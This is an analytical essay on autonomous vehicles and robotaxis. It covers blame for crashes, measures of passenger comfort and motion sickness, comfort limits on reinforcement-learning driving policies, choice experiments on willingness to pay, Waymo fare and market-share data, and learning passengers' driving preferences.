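In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station who would be most responsible if an autonomous ambulance crashed, after explaining that the crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. For ordinary driving, 21 chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The answers hardly changed for emergency driving, although trust in the ambulance fell. Those who blamed the crew in both conditions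 gave them about 85% of the responsibility.

Fire crews may feel a professional duty that a robotaxi passenger would not, and these firefighters all worked at one station. Still, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which people held even the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the danger. In other studies they describe, people blamed humans less as automation increased, and held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by an AV than for one caused by a human driver. Blame can directly affect acceptance, as with one firefighter who would refuse to use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

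Public blame also differs from a finding about what caused a crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 driverless crashes worth reporting, but they had to rely on accounts written by the companies, which can be misleading. A language model that Jang used to read such accounts identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact suggested that the AV had hit the other vehicle.

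An accurate account of who hit whom can still miss part of the cause. A driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi will usually get the blame, but the robotaxi may have braked for no good reason. Waymo's smallest reduction in injury crashes is for rear-end collisions, at 48%, against 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions. Its cars could be braking too sharply, but the smaller reduction could also be because a stationary car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. To find out, investigators would need the car's speed and braking in the seconds before each collision, and the reports companies file with NHTSA don't give a second-by-second record.

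## Measuring comfort and setting limits on how the car moves

A second-by-second record of speed and braking would also help to explain how a ride felt. Passengers can be uncomfortable because the car pushes their bodies around, because its motion makes them sick, or because they don't like what it is doing. Researchers need to measure these separately. For example, a car that follows a van too closely at a steady speed puts almost no force on its passengers but may still frighten them. Half an hour of gentle swaying can make a calm passenger sick.

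### Forces on the body

Longitudinal acceleration is how quickly a car speeds up or slows down. Passengers feel lateral acceleration as a sideways push in a bend. It equals *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the car's speed and *r* is the radius of the bend, so taking a bend 20% faster increases it by 44%. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Two drivers may both brake at 2 m/s², but the one who stamps on the pedal causes far more jerk than the one who presses it gradually.

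Bae, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar*, proposed the Occupant's Preference Metric, a set of five limits on how hard a vehicle accelerates, brakes and corners, and on its jerk lengthways and sideways. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, explain the evidence behind the metric's three versions. The strictest, for public transport, comes from data on standing passengers losing their balance. The normal version uses thresholds for people sitting in a car. The aggressive version uses the extremes of observed human driving, so it shows what drivers do rather than what their passengers like.

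*Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus* (Bae, Moon and Seo, 2019) limits acceleration to 0.9 m/s² and jerk to 0.6 m/s³. These limits are strict for a car, which would have to take a bend with a 20-metre radius at about 15 km/h and would need about 77 metres to stop from 40 km/h. At that speed, it would have to exceed both limits to stop for a pedestrian who stepped out 20 metres ahead.

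Other published limits vary widely. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reviews several and reports an experiment to find new ones.

| Source | Acceleration, m/s² | Jerk, m/s³ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae, Moon and Seo | 0.9 lengthways or sideways | 0.6 | Criteria for public transport |
| Hoberock (1976) | 1.08 to 1.47 lengthways | 2.94 | Survey of comfort in public transport |
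| Förstberg (2000) | 0.84 sideways | 0.42 | Level at which 20% of Swedish rail passengers reported discomfort |
| Förstberg (2000) | 1.18 sideways | 0.6 | Level at which 50% did |
| ISO 22179 (2009), for adaptive cruise control | 2 to 4 speeding up, 3.5 to 5 braking, depending on speed | 2.5 to 5 when braking | None given |
| de Winkel and colleagues | 1.23 forwards, 1.13 backwards, 0.98 sideways | No clear limit | 23 people in a moving simulator |

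The jerk limits are especially hard to compare, because researchers smooth their acceleration data in different ways before calculating jerk. When Förstberg used a different filter, the jerk limit rose from 0.42 to 1.18 m/s³ and the acceleration limit fell from 0.84 to 0.52 m/s². A jerk limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which filter was used.

De Winkel and colleagues had university staff and students sit in the simulator with their eyes closed and rate 136 short pushes. Participants scored each push against a typical one worth 100, then said which scores they would call "Excellent", "So-so", "Terrible" and so on. Forward pushes felt excellent up to about 0.28 m/s² and so-so up to 1.23. The estimated threshold for "Terrible" was 2.12, extrapolated because the strongest push peaked at 2.0. People tolerated sideways pushes least, probably because a car seat gives less support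 at the sides.

Higher jerk made the pushes slightly less uncomfortable on average, probably because a push with higher jerk ends sooner for the same peak acceleration. However, 6 of the 23 participants felt the opposite. The simulator could move only about half a metre from its centre, so it couldn't produce pushes that were both strong and long, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of jerk from that of duration. The experiment also didn't test the very abrupt changes in acceleration that occur in hard braking. These results are a good reason to doubt precise jerk limits, but they don't show that passengers like high jerk.

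Ordinary drivers often exceed the limits in the table. De Winkel and colleagues recorded urban driving in The Hague and found a 99th-percentile acceleration of 2.2 m/s², which their participants would have called terrible. Passengers may accept this partly because they can anticipate it, for example when they see a red light ahead. Several participants said that not knowing when the next push would come was uncomfortable in itself.

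Engineers also use ISO 2631, an international standard for human exposure to vibration. It averages acceleration over time, giving more weight to the frequencies people find most unpleasant. *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, 2022) lists the standard's comfort grades, which run from "not uncomfortable" below 0.315 m/s² to "extremely uncomfortable" above 2 m/s². The grades overlap, so a ride that scores 0.9 m/s² is both "fairly uncomfortable" and "uncomfortable". The standard may suit vibration from the road surface, but it is poor at predicting how comfortable people find single manoeuvres. In de Winkel and colleagues' experiment, the standard's vibration model typically explained 24% of the variation in a person's ratings, compared with 75% for a model based mainly on peak acceleration.

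### Driving software that ignores comfort

Engineers increasingly train driving software by reinforcement learning. The software drives in a simulator, receives rewards for reaching its destination without crashing, and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Many simulators let the policy choose any acceleration and steering command from a fixed list every tenth of a second and don't limit jerk, so a simulated car can go from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second.

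Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained policies on 80,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested them on 10,000 others. Without comfort limits, the policies avoided collisions partly by swerving and braking violently at the last second. These policies broke even the aggressive limits on well over a quarter of time steps, and their worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. Passengers wouldn't accept such a ride. A real car also couldn't perform some of these manoeuvres, so the low collision rate was partly an artefact of the simulator.

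To keep steering commands within the limits, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recalculated the acceptable range at every step and spread all 91 available commands across it. This kept violations well below 1%. Replacing any command outside the limits with the nearest one inside them would reduce the policy's fine control at high speed, because the acceptable range shrinks quickly as speed rises and many different commands would turn into the same one.

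| Policy | Reached destination | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| No comfort limits | 98.74% | 0.48% |
| Recalculated range, aggressive limits | 96.89% | 1.65% |
| Recalculated range, normal limits | 92.73% | 2.27% |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that the limits do little harm to performance. That is fair for the share of cars that reached their destination under the aggressive limits, but collisions more than tripled. Some of the lost safety existed only in the simulator, and the figures can't be used to predict crashes on real roads. Still, collisions rose again when the limits tightened from aggressive to normal, and human drivers can and do brake harder than the normal limits allow. It would be sensible to apply tight limits to routine driving and relax them in an emergency.

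Keeping within the limits also doesn't guarantee a pleasant ride. The policy with aggressive limits never drove more harshly than an aggressive human, but it spent about 74% of its driving time accelerating or braking harder than the normal limits allow. Penalising harsh driving during training, an alternative to limits, encourages smoothness but still lets the policy choose a violent manoeuvre when the reward is large enough. The two methods can work together, with firm limits ruling out the worst motion and penalties discouraging the policy from driving close to those limits.

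### Motion sickness

Aledhari, Rahouti and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* that nobody has conclusively established what causes motion sickness. The most common explanation is sensory conflict. In this account, the brain compares the acceleration detected by the inner ear's balance organs with what the eyes see and with the motion it expected, and people feel sick when these keep disagreeing.

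Drivers rarely get carsick because they decide when to turn and brake, so they know what motion to expect. A passenger who watches the road can see a bend coming. Someone reading a phone sees a still page while her inner ear detects a turn, and she gets no warning of the next one. Everyone in a robotaxi is a passenger, and many people look forward to robotaxis because they could read or work on the way. According to *An eco-driving approach for ride comfort improvement* (Mata-Carballeira, del Campo and Asua, 2021), such activities make motion sickness worse.

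If the theory is right, warning passengers about the car's next movement should help. Aledhari and colleagues describe a test by Li and Chen in which 20 participants reported less sickness with a seat cushion that vibrated before the car moved.

Researchers often measure motion sickness with the Misery Scale (MISC), which runs from 0 for no problems to 10 for vomiting. Scores of 1 to 5 cover unease and symptoms such as dizziness, sweating and headache, and nausea starts at 6. People can give a score in a second or two, so researchers can ask repeatedly during a ride. In one laboratory study that Aledhari and colleagues describe, participants gave a score every 30 seconds, and a session stopped if the participant reached 6.

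The scale tracks how far symptoms have progressed, which isn't quite the same as how bad someone feels. Reuten and colleagues found that unpleasantness generally increased with the symptoms but eased briefly at the onset of nausea, so a passenger who moves from 5 to 6 may feel slightly better at first. Averages can also hide the people who feel worst. In Bhalla and colleagues' simulator study, the mean score was 0.94 after the first drive and 1.00 after the second, but the standard deviation rose from 1.36 to 2.18, probably because a few people felt much worse. Reporting how many people reached 6 is more useful than reporting the mean.

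### Calculating a motion sickness dose

Engineers can estimate sickness from the car's motion alone. ISO 2631-1, the main part of the vibration standard, defines a motion sickness dose value (MSDV) for a ride lasting *T* seconds:

MSDV = √(∫₀ᵀ *a*(*t*)² d*t*)

Here *a*(*t*) is the acceleration at time *t*, after a filter that mainly keeps motion between 0.1 and 0.3 Hz, or one cycle every 3 to 10 seconds. This is much slower than the vibration from a rough road but typical of a car speeding up and slowing down in traffic.

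If the filtered acceleration has a root mean square of 0.5 m/s² over 20 minutes (1,200 seconds), the dose is 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17.3. In the standard, the estimated percentage of people who will vomit is one third of the dose, or about 6% here. Doubling the acceleration would double this to about 12%, but doubling the length of the ride would raise it only to about 8%.

Even gentle driving can produce such a dose. Suppose a car speeds up and slows down slightly on an eight-second cycle, so that its speed drifts about 3 km/h above and below the average. Its acceleration peaks at 0.7 m/s² and its jerk at about 0.55 m/s³, both within Bae, Moon and Seo's strict limits for a shuttle bus. But 20 minutes of this would give nearly the same dose as the example. Limits on peak acceleration and jerk therefore can't prevent motion sickness on their own.

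The 6% is a rough guess for a car, because the factor of one third comes from studies of vertical motion, the kind that makes people sick on ships, and the motion in a car is mostly horizontal. Asua and colleagues recorded acceleration on a 26-kilometre route near Bilbao, with three drivers and two cars, and found that braking, accelerating and cornering contributed far more to discomfort than vertical motion did. ISO 2631-1 has no guidance on how to interpret the dose for horizontal motion.

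The filter may also be wrong for cars. The vibration researcher Michael Griffin proposed one for horizontal motion that keeps frequencies down to 0.02 Hz, or one cycle every 50 seconds. Mata-Carballeira and colleagues used this filter with a formula that keeps the factor of one third for longitudinal motion but multiplies it by √2 for lateral motion. A ride with a dose of 17.3 in each direction would then make about 10% of passengers vomit. But no version of the formula accounts for whether passengers are reading, and many people will ask to get out long before they vomit. The dose is more useful for comparing two ways of driving the same route than for predicting how many passengers will be ill.

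The arithmetic in published studies is worth checking. The dose formula printed in Mata-Carballeira and colleagues' paper, for example, leaves out the square root, which would turn a dose of 17.3 into 300. A third of 300 is 100, implying that 100% of passengers would vomit.

### Unease at what the car is doing

Discomfort doesn't depend on force alone, and the clearest evidence comes from a stationary simulator. Bhalla and colleagues' 31 participants sat still through two drives, with no acceleration or jerk, while screens showed events such as a truck overtaking unexpectedly and an ambulance approaching in a tunnel. Most reported little or no sickness. Their discomfort still varied during the drives, and in the second it was closely tied to how little they trusted the car. A real ride could likewise feel uncomfortable even if it stayed within every physical limit.

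Distance from other vehicles is probably one of the main reasons. A car travelling 10 metres behind a van at a steady 50 km/h is not speeding up or slowing down, but its passengers are only 0.7 seconds behind the van. The psychologist Heikki Summala argued that people feel comfortable when they have enough space and time around them to stay safe. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Level 2 driving by He and colleagues that supports this. When another car merged or braked hard in front, people's trust and sense of risk depended on the smallest gap and on the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. Peng and colleagues caution that distance may not affect comfort in exactly the same way as it affects trust and perceived risk.

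Some engineers already treat distance as a comfort limit. In *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control with Clearance Constraints from Questionnaires*, Lim, Kim and Kim (2026) ask users how much room they want around the car and use the answers as limits in the car's planning software.

Peng and colleagues measured both motion and distance as 24 people rode in a moving simulator along a copy of a real British road. The simulator used three driving styles: recordings of a defensive human driver and an aggressive one, and a machine-learning controller. Participants rated their comfort from −5 to +5 on each of 24 sections of the road. Sideways and turning motion affected comfort more than speeding up and braking did.

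People also drove the route themselves, and tended to be more comfortable when the automated car's speed, longitudinal jerk, turning and lane position were similar to their own. Lane position was on this list even though driving half a metre further left puts no extra force on anyone. The machine-learning controller stayed near the centre of the lane, whereas human drivers cut the corners, so a car that follows the lane markings perfectly may seem slightly odd to its passengers. Copying the owner's driving may still not suit every car, because people may want a different style when someone else is driving.

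### Choosing how to measure unease

A questionnaire at the end of a ride is easy to run, but it relies on the passenger's memory and gives one answer for the whole trip. If a passenger scores a 20-minute ride at 3 out of 5, the researchers can't tell whether it was mediocre throughout or excellent apart from one frightening merge. Asking for a rating after each section of road, as Peng and colleagues did, makes it much easier to find the cause of a low score.

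Hand-held devices such as Bhalla and colleagues' lever give even more detail. The harder a passenger squeezes, the higher the discomfort score, from 0 to 100. But a passenger who gets distracted and stops squeezing is recorded as fully comfortable. The score also rises shortly after the event that caused it, because people take a moment to react. Researchers can estimate this delay with a practice event whose timing they know.

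Researchers can record physiological signals without any effort from the passenger, but a racing heart could mean fear, excitement or the onset of nausea. Such signals also predicted discomfort poorly in Bhalla and colleagues' study. They may help show when something happened, but researchers still need to ask the passenger what it was.

### Running a comfort test

To test whether passengers find a gentler braking style more comfortable than the current one, an operator should have the same people ride with both styles on the same route, because different people may use the rating scale differently. Half of them should start with each style, so that tiredness and growing familiarity affect both equally. If the true difference is half a standard deviation, about 34 people would give the test an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 128 people.

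Peng and colleagues' procedure is a good model. They told participants what "comfortable" meant, gave them a practice ride, prompted each rating with a beep and the words "rate now", and split the rides over two days to limit fatigue. A test of braking should also ask separately about physical comfort and unease, and collect a MISC score before the ride and every few minutes during it. Otherwise, gentler braking could appear to make no difference if it feels smoother but makes people worry that the car won't stop in time.

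The researchers also need to record how the car moved, using a sensor fixed firmly near the passenger. An ordinary smartphone is good enough; Asua and colleagues used one that took up to 100 readings a second. The researchers should measure the cabin's actual motion, not the software's commands. Peng and colleagues' machine-learning controller sometimes commanded braking of 10 m/s², which the simulator couldn't produce, so participants never felt it. Recording the distance to other vehicles as well would help explain any unease that the motion can't.

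Small sensor errors can cause large errors in calculated jerk. If noise makes two acceleration readings taken a hundredth of a second apart differ by 0.05 m/s², the apparent jerk is 5 m/s³, about eight times the limit for a shuttle bus. Smoothing removes this noise but can also remove real jolts. The researchers should choose the filter before seeing the ratings, use it for both braking styles and publish its settings.

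Motion sickness builds up and takes time to fade. If both rides are on the same afternoon, someone who felt ill on the first may rate the second badly whatever the braking was like, so separate days are safer. Rides also need to be long enough, since a five-minute trip may end before anyone feels ill. The results must include people who drop out. If 6 of 30 passengers leave with a MISC score of 6 and the other 24 average 1, the true average is 2, but counting only those who finished would give 1. Recruitment can bias the results in the same way. Peng and colleagues excluded people with severe motion sickness, which is sensible in a simulator, but an operator that did so would learn nothing about the customers most likely to stop using its cars.

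Repeated ratings from one person aren't independent. Peng and colleagues' 24 participants could give up to 1,728 comfort ratings in total, but someone who dislikes automated cars will tend to give low ratings throughout. Treating the ratings as independent would make chance differences look statistically significant. Peng and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which account for this by estimating each person's usual rating along with the effect of the driving.

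Even a careful test can underestimate motion sickness if participants have to rate the driving every minute. They will watch the road, which helps protect them from sickness, while many real passengers will be looking at their phones. In at least some of the rides, participants should therefore read and stop only occasionally to give a MISC score.

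## Finding out what people prefer and what they would pay

A comfort test can show that passengers like gentler braking, but not whether they would accept a slower or more expensive ride to get it. To learn that, researchers have to study choices, hypothetical or real, in which people give up one thing to get another.

### Building a choice experiment

In a choice experiment, respondents see a series of cards and pick one option from each. The options differ in their attributes, such as fare and waiting time, and each attribute has a few possible levels, such as fares of $10, $12 and $14. One card might look like this:

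| | Ride A | Ride B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | None | Human |
| Fare | $12 | $14 |
| Wait | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

With three fares and three waits for each ride, there are 81 possible cards. That is too many for one person to answer, so each person sees perhaps eight. Researchers choose the cards so that the attributes vary independently. If the driverless ride were cheaper on every card, they couldn't tell whether people chose it because they liked it or because it saved them money.

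The cards should also include what people use now, at believable prices. *Exclusive and Shared Electric Flying Taxis* (2026), a study of an even less familiar service, offered respondents a private vehicle, a ground taxi and public transport alongside two kinds of flying taxi, with ground taxi prices based on real fares in Dubai.

### Turning choices into dollars

Researchers usually analyse the answers with a logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1974. The model gives each ride a score, its utility (*V*). With invented coefficients, the equation might be:

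*V* = −0.20 × fare in dollars − 0.08 × wait in minutes − 0.50 if there is no driver

The probability of choosing ride A over ride B is then:

P(A) = e^(*V*_A) / (e^(*V*_A) + e^(*V*_B))

On the card above, ride A scores −3.14 and ride B scores −3.28, so about 53% of people would choose the driverless ride. In a real study, software searches for the coefficients that make the respondents' choices most probable.

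Willingness to pay for an attribute is its coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, with the sign changed. For "no driver" this is −(−0.50)/(−0.20), or −$2.50, so a driverless ride must be $2.50 cheaper before people are as likely to choose it as a ride with a driver. At equal fares and waits, 38% choose the driverless ride. People would pay $0.40 to avoid each minute of waiting.

Some people may pay extra even when the average is negative. With these coefficients, 29% of people would choose the driverless ride if it cost $2 more.

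Willingness to pay is a ratio of two estimates, so it can be imprecise. If the standard errors were 0.04 for the cost coefficient and 0.15 for "no driver", and the two errors were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly $0.70 to $4.30. A company that saw only the $2.50 estimate might set its discount far too high or too low.

The simple logit also gives everyone the same coefficients. A mixed logit lets them vary from person to person, but dividing by a cost coefficient close to zero then gives an implausibly high estimate of what that person would pay. With a cost coefficient of −0.01, the $2.50 becomes $50. Researchers can avoid this by rewriting the equation so that the model estimates willingness to pay directly. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) gives a unified treatment of the two forms.

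Forecasts from a simple logit model also need checking, because the model assumes that a new option takes customers from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares. If buses and taxis each had half the market and robotaxis were equally attractive, the model would give each of the three a third of the market. In reality, robotaxis would probably take more riders from taxis than from buses.

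### What people said they would choose

In *User preferences regarding autonomous vehicles* (2017), Haboucha, Ishaq and Shiftan asked 721 people in Israel and North America to choose between commuting in their regular car, buying an AV, and using a shared AV from an on-demand fleet. Respondents chose their regular car 44% of the time. The researchers estimated that only 75% would use the shared service even if it were free.

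No discount on the fare would have persuaded the other quarter. A model that puts a dollar value on everything has trouble representing such refusals. These people may not all have feared the technology. Someone who keeps two child seats and a pushchair in the car, for example, could reasonably turn down a shared car, even a free one.

Daziano, Sarrias and Leard surveyed 1,260 Americans for *Are consumers willing to pay to let cars drive for them?* (2017). They estimated that the average household would pay about $4,900 extra for a fully automated car, but many would pay nothing and a sizeable group would pay more than $10,000. Respondents could not buy or ride in such a car at the time.

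### What riders pay

In June 2025 the fare-comparison app Obi reported that a Waymo ride cost on average 41% more than a Lyft and 31% more than an Uber. The premium then shrank. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives Obi's average San Francisco fares, based on nearly 95,000 rides, and the average waits for late November 2025 to 1 January 2026.

| Service | Average fare | Average wait |
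|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

Waymo was now 27% more expensive than Lyft and 13% more expensive than Uber. A 13% tip for the Uber driver would have made the Uber and Waymo rides cost the same. We can't infer much about demand for driverless rides from Tesla's low fares, because its cars still had an employee on board and, as Axios notes, the company was probably subsidising the rides.

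Waymo also sells shorter waits as part of a subscription. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes an invitation-only plan with priority matching, free cancellations and 10% loyalty credits. If the credits apply to all spending on rides, anyone who spends $300 a month gets the fee back and may subscribe without valuing the shorter wait. A choice experiment could separate the value of each benefit better than sales figures can.

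Market share is harder to interpret than fares. The data company YipitData put Waymo's share of the San Francisco market at 27% in spring 2025, according to *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (The Star, 2025). *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports YipitData estimates for June 2026 of 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix.

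This probably isn't a collapse in San Francisco, though it looks like one. A slide from the investment firm BOND shows that the 27% covered only the zone where Waymo operated, and Darth Sahara warns that the area behind the newer figures has changed as the service expanded. Meanwhile, the number of rides was growing. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state.

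These are also shares of spending rather than rides. If a Waymo ride costs 20% more than a rival's, 15% of spending is about 13% of rides.

### Where Waymo's riders came from

Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* reports, from card payments, that Uber customers were spending 7.5% less on Uber four quarters after their first Waymo ride. This drop alone doesn't show that they switched to Waymo, because customers who never tried Waymo may also have spent less. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) includes a comparison group. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8% among 268 Uber riders who had started using Waymo and by 13.2% among 9,493 in the same cities who never used it.

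Waymo adopters' total rides on Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 in six months, while everyone else's fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Some of the Waymo rides may have replaced trips by bus or private car, or staying at home. Others may have replaced Uber rides that the adopters would otherwise have added, since people who try a new service may be those whose need for rides is growing. YipitData doesn't claim to have found a cause.

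Earnest Analytics found that over 33% of Waymo customers returned 13 quarters after their first payment, compared with 23% for Uber and 14% for Lyft. Waymo's earliest customers were probably unusually keen, so later ones may be less loyal. Still, three years is too long for novelty to explain much of Waymo's retention.

### Why surveys and bookings disagree

In the YouGov poll, only 6% of Britons would choose a driverless taxi over one with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal. Yet Waymo takes around 15% of spending in three American markets while charging more than its rivals. Differences between Britain and California explain some of that gap, but much of it would remain if both figures came from the same city.

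Someone who takes a taxi twice a year counts as much in a poll as someone who takes one every day, whereas market share counts every ride. Early Waymo users were heavy users of ride-hailing before they tried it. A small fleet can also fill its cars with enthusiasts. Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars in the San Francisco area at the time of Obi's second study, so it could charge a premium that most residents would have refused. We can learn from that premium what Waymo's keenest customers will pay, but almost nothing about what other people would pay.

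People's answers also depend on what they compare AVs with. *What Drives People's Willingness to Adopt Autonomous Vehicles?* (2023), a review of 50 publications, cites an American survey in which 41% were interested in using AVs at $1 a mile and only 3% at $3 a mile. (The review swaps the two prices by mistake.) Waymo riders in San Francisco pay more than $6 a mile, based on Obi's (2026) finding that Tesla's price of $1.99 per kilometre was less than half what Waymo, Uber and Lyft charged. A price of $3 a mile would seem expensive compared with driving your own car but cheap compared with an Uber.

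The prices of the alternatives change too. Waymo's fares fell during 2025 while Uber's and Lyft's rose, and Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* reports that Uber's national median price rose another 10.3% in the year to mid-2026. Waymo could gain riders from these price changes even if people didn't come to like driverless cars any more than before.

Surveys can also overstate what people would pay, because respondents don't have to pay what they offer. In Obi's 2025 survey, 42.7% said they would pay a premium of up to $10 for a Waymo. Among people who had used one, 70% preferred it to Uber or Lyft, but that figure leaves out most people who expected to dislike it, because they had not tried it.

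Booking records can also mislead. Ride-hailing companies raise fares when demand is high, so a chart of fares against bookings can make it look as if higher fares lead people to book more. An operator could estimate the effect of price much better by giving randomly chosen riders different discounts for the same trip. Outside researchers can't set fares, but they can give a choice experiment to people who share their ride receipts, then check whether a model fitted to their choices predicts what each person books over the following months.

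### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

A driving style is harder to describe on a survey card than a fare. Most people can't say how many metres they like to keep from the vehicle ahead, so researchers let them try several styles and pick one.

One obvious approach is to copy the owner's driving style. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a stationary simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. On a later day they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell them that one of the styles was theirs. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own jerky steering.

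To compare the styles, Basu and colleagues calculated a defensiveness score from features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. On average, students preferred a more defensive style than their own, though the difference was clear in only two of the four driving tasks. In each task, 80% to 93% picked the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. Defensiveness scores had a correlation of 0.86 between the style students preferred and the style they thought was theirs, but only 0.40 between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style.

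Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, and may have assumed that any driving they liked was their own. The statistical test also treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, so the evidence for a preference for more defensive driving is weaker than the published *p*-value of 0.012 suggests.

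Most later studies also found that people don't want an exact copy of their own driving. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, found that people misidentified their own style and generally rated it well below two calmer ones. In a survey of 352 people, most wanted a self-driving car to drive like a less aggressive version of themselves. Peng and colleagues' participants, however, tended to be more comfortable with driving like their own. These findings are compatible if people like driving that is similar to their own but calmer.

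Preferences may also change. The 2024 study suggests that people who come to trust the cars could grow comfortable with more aggressive driving, a style that would suit the robotaxi users who complain that the cars are too cautious.

Some driving styles are hard to tell apart until the car has to react to something. Participants in the 2024 study struggled to distinguish the styles they had just experienced. But all of van Elburg and colleagues' participants correctly said whether the car was driving calmly or dynamically when it had to stop for a pedestrian. A preference test on an empty road may therefore find no preference.

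### Learning from pairs of rides

If people can't demonstrate the driving they want, a car could learn it from comparisons. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, built a controller that does this in simulation. It gives every ride a penalty for slowness, one for motion sickness and one for hard acceleration, and learns how much weight a passenger puts on each. The probability that the passenger prefers ride *a* to ride *b* is:

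P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^(*w*·*r*(*a*)) / (e^(*w*·*r*(*a*)) + e^(*w*·*r*(*b*)))

Here *r* lists the three penalties as negative numbers, *w* lists their weights, and *w*·*r* is the sum of each penalty times its weight. This is the logit formula again, with features of the driving in place of fares and waits.

In an invented example, ride *a* has penalties of 10 for slowness, 4 for sickness and 2 for acceleration, and ride *b* has 8, 9 and 5. A passenger with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would prefer the slower, gentler ride *a* with a probability of 65%. For a passenger in more of a hurry, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, that probability is 31%. If the controller initially assigns the two types equal probability and the passenger prefers *b*, the probability that she is the hurried type rises from 50% to 66%. Each further comparison shifts the estimate. To learn faster, the controller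 picks pairs of rides for which the passenger's choice is hard to predict.

Mo and colleagues tried this on three simulated passengers. Alice cared only about speed, Bob balanced speed against comfort and sickness, and Zoey liked speed but hated reaching even the first point on the 0-to-10 sickness scale. They simulated each passenger at three levels of proneness to motion sickness, which made nine cases. After 256 practice rides of up to a minute each, the average emotion score on four test rides had improved from the start in seven of the nine.

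Some of the seven improvements were slight. Bob's score in his least sickness-prone version rose from 15.43 to 15.49, and in two of Alice's cases only one of the four test rides improved. One of the two failures was severe, with the most sickness-prone version of Zoey crossing her threshold for 7.75 seconds on one ride and her average score falling from 0.75 to −33.25. A weighted sum lets a little more speed make up for a little more sickness, but Zoey would not accept that trade at any speed, much like the commuters who would refuse a free shared AV.

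The learned weights also don't measure the passenger's values. Bob's feelings followed the same formula in all three versions, yet the controller's weight on sickness was 0.81 for the Bob least prone to sickness and 0.03 for the Bob most prone to it. Hard acceleration also causes sickness, so different weights can explain the same comparisons.

A real passenger who rode twice a day would need more than four months to take 256 rides, and her tastes might change in that time. The controller also relies on the assumptions that a sensor can measure her emotions continuously and that she prefers whichever ride has the higher average reading. That is doubtful, since facial expressions revealed so little in van Elburg and colleagues' study. Asking her which of each day's two rides she preferred would be slower but much more trustworthy.

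### When passengers' preferences affect other people

Mo and colleagues kept the weight on collision risk fixed, so a passenger in a hurry couldn't train the car to put other people at greater risk. There is evidence that passengers' wishes would sometimes conflict with everyone else's safety.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, 2016) reported six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. In another survey, people imagined riding with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy two kinds of AV. The median was 50 for an AV that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people.

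Participants approved of cars that minimise deaths and wanted other people to buy them, but would rather ride in one that put its passengers first. Regulation could in principle solve this by making all cars follow the same rule, but the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 to 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law might cause more deaths overall by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

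Critics reply that these dilemmas hardly ever happen. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) cites Nyholm and Smids for this objection, and Himmelreich for the view that ordinary conflicts deserve more attention, such as how far to slow down at a crossing with a poor view. The crash record supports the critics, since Waymo's cars seldom injure pedestrians, and a crash with a pedestrian needn't involve a choice between the pedestrian's life and the passenger's.

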